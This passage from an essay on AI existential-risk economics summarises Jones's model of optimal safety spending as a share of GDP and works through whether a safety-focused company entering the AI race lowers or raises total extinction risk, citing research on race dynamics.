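The optimist in the first row should be willing to give up as much for a one-point reduction in risk as the pessimist in the last. They may disagree about how difficult that reduction is, since a point could be harder to remove when only five remain. Someone who is optimistic about the benefits has the most reason to reduce the risk, because each point is worth ten times as much if the good future is worth 30 instead of 3.

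So someone who believes the good outweighs the bad does not yet have a reason to reject any precaution. They have to compare what the precaution would lose with the 0.03, or whatever a point is worth to them, and the overall balance does not affect that comparison.

### How much should people spend on safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to money, assuming that somebody will develop AI. At the usual American value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

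What people should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, a typical American sets aside part of each year's income for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or becomes safe. If *x* is the share of income spent, the risk is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of that risk that money can remove, and *α* is how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, and part of the risk remains however much people spend. People should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety would do them only as much good as a dollar of ordinary consumption. This calculation uses the value of life after the danger has passed but not the value of a world without AI, so the result doesn't depend on whether AI is worth the risk overall.

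Jones starts with a 1 per cent risk, half of it removable, and assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

| Change to the starting values | Best spending, as a share of yearly GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
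| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life after AI is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people also count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Spending is highest when it is moderately effective. If it is less effective, people get little for it, and if it is very effective, they can buy most of the available safety cheaply. The $15 million row shows that people who expect more from AI should spend more on making it safe. Jones doesn't consider a risk as high as Musk's, but under Jones's formula a 20 per cent risk would justify spending about 46 per cent of GDP a year.

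Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of them, which happens when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. For example, with the other starting values unchanged, the best amount is zero if the risk is only 0.1 per cent, or if spending is a fifth as effective. With risks of up to 10 per cent, the average rises to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending falls to 12.8 per cent.

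The averages come from ranges that Jones chose, and he has no data on how much safety a year's GDP would buy. There are also too few researchers to put several per cent of GDP to good use straight away. I therefore wouldn't rely on 8.1 per cent or any other exact figure. The more useful result is that a risk far below most experts' estimates can justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, even for people who care only about their own lives. For comparison, Jones puts the mortality risk from Covid-19 at roughly 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response, though he concedes that few people think this was the right amount.

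In Jones's model, a typical American pays for safety and gets all the benefit. An AI company that pays for safety shares the benefit with eight billion people, so it will spend too little if it considers only its own interests. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

### A careful company joins the race

A company can't always lower the risk by being careful itself, because its rivals are building AI too. Suppose that the existing developers run a 25 per cent risk of extinction between them. A new company would run only a 20 per cent risk if it finished first, and it has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If it changes nothing else, its entry lowers the total risk to

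0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 25 = 23.5 per cent

which is a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. But its entry might also make everyone hurry. If that adds 2 points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 25.5 per cent, and the world would have been safer without the careful company.

Entering the race reduces the risk if the company's chance of finishing first, multiplied by its safety advantage, is greater than the risk it adds by speeding up the race. If its safety advantage is 5 percentage points and its entry adds 2 points of risk, the company would need a better than 40 per cent chance of finishing first.

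Developers often defend themselves by saying that someone will build it anyway. If that is true, their 20 per cent risk should be compared with 25 per cent rather than with no risk at all. But the same argument limits how much good they can claim to do. The company in the example can take credit for 1.5 points at most, and only if it leaves the speed of the race unchanged. If it has misjudged its own methods and its true risk is 24 per cent, it can take credit for 0.3 points.

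The company could do more good by influencing its rivals. If they copied its safety methods and lowered their own risk from 25 to 23 per cent, the total risk would be 22.1 per cent, or 24.1 per cent with the race effect. Entry would then be worthwhile, mainly because the company had made its rivals safer. It might be able to share those methods without building the most powerful systems itself, though rivals may pay more attention to a competitor.

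### Is there evidence for either effect?

Several theoretical models support the race effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes one by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each firm can lower its safety to improve its chance of winning, and its rivals then do the same. The model also includes how much a firm minds losing. A firm that doesn't mind at all gains as much from a rival's safe success as from its own, so it has no reason to lower its safety, but even a careful company has a reason if it is determined to win.

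Fear of extinction may not slow a race between AI developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which a catastrophe harms the winner and the loser equally. The size of the catastrophe therefore cancels out when a developer compares launching first with letting a rival launch, and both launch early however large it would be. This is less plausible if one developer is much safer than the other, because the risk then depends on who wins.

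*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race where unsafe development was faster but put the player at risk. In exploratory analyses, players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what had happened earlier in the game. Once the analyses accounted for these factors, players' measured attitudes to risk didn't significantly predict who would choose unsafe development.

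That result raises two problems for the careful company. Its entry could put another developer behind and lead that developer to take more risks. And if the company itself falls behind, it may not keep its own risk at 20 per cent, despite its good intentions. Something similar may already have happened in the industry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several safety researchers left leading laboratories in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. Still, a game with small stakes is weak evidence about companies whose staff would die in the catastrophe.

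A race can affect governments as well as companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of falling behind competitors. The same reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. If a new company's success makes the race look closer, it may affect risk partly by influencing politics.

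Competition doesn't always make things worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability, agreements between developers and the commercial value of reliable systems can all encourage developers to be more careful, and that researchers need to establish the effect in each setting. A customer who needs dependable software may prefer a careful company, and its rivals may then have to improve.

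This evidence doesn't show whether the race effect is 2 points, 0.2 or less than zero. The company's 5-point advantage is just as hard to establish. METR's reviewers couldn't confidently rule out misalignment at Anthropic from Anthropic's own report, so an outsider could hardly measure a 5-point difference between two companies. But the evidence does suggest that a careful company should not assume the race effect is zero, as people often do when they argue that "someone will build it anyway".

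Entry could also change how good the future is if humanity survives. Forethought would like no single company or country to dominate the institutions that govern advanced AI, and another strong developer might help to spread that power. In the example, entry with the race effect lowers the chance of survival from 75 to 74.5 per cent, but it would still be worthwhile if it made the surviving future more than about 0.7 per cent better. A new company that concentrated power further would reduce both the chance of survival and the value of the future if humanity survives.
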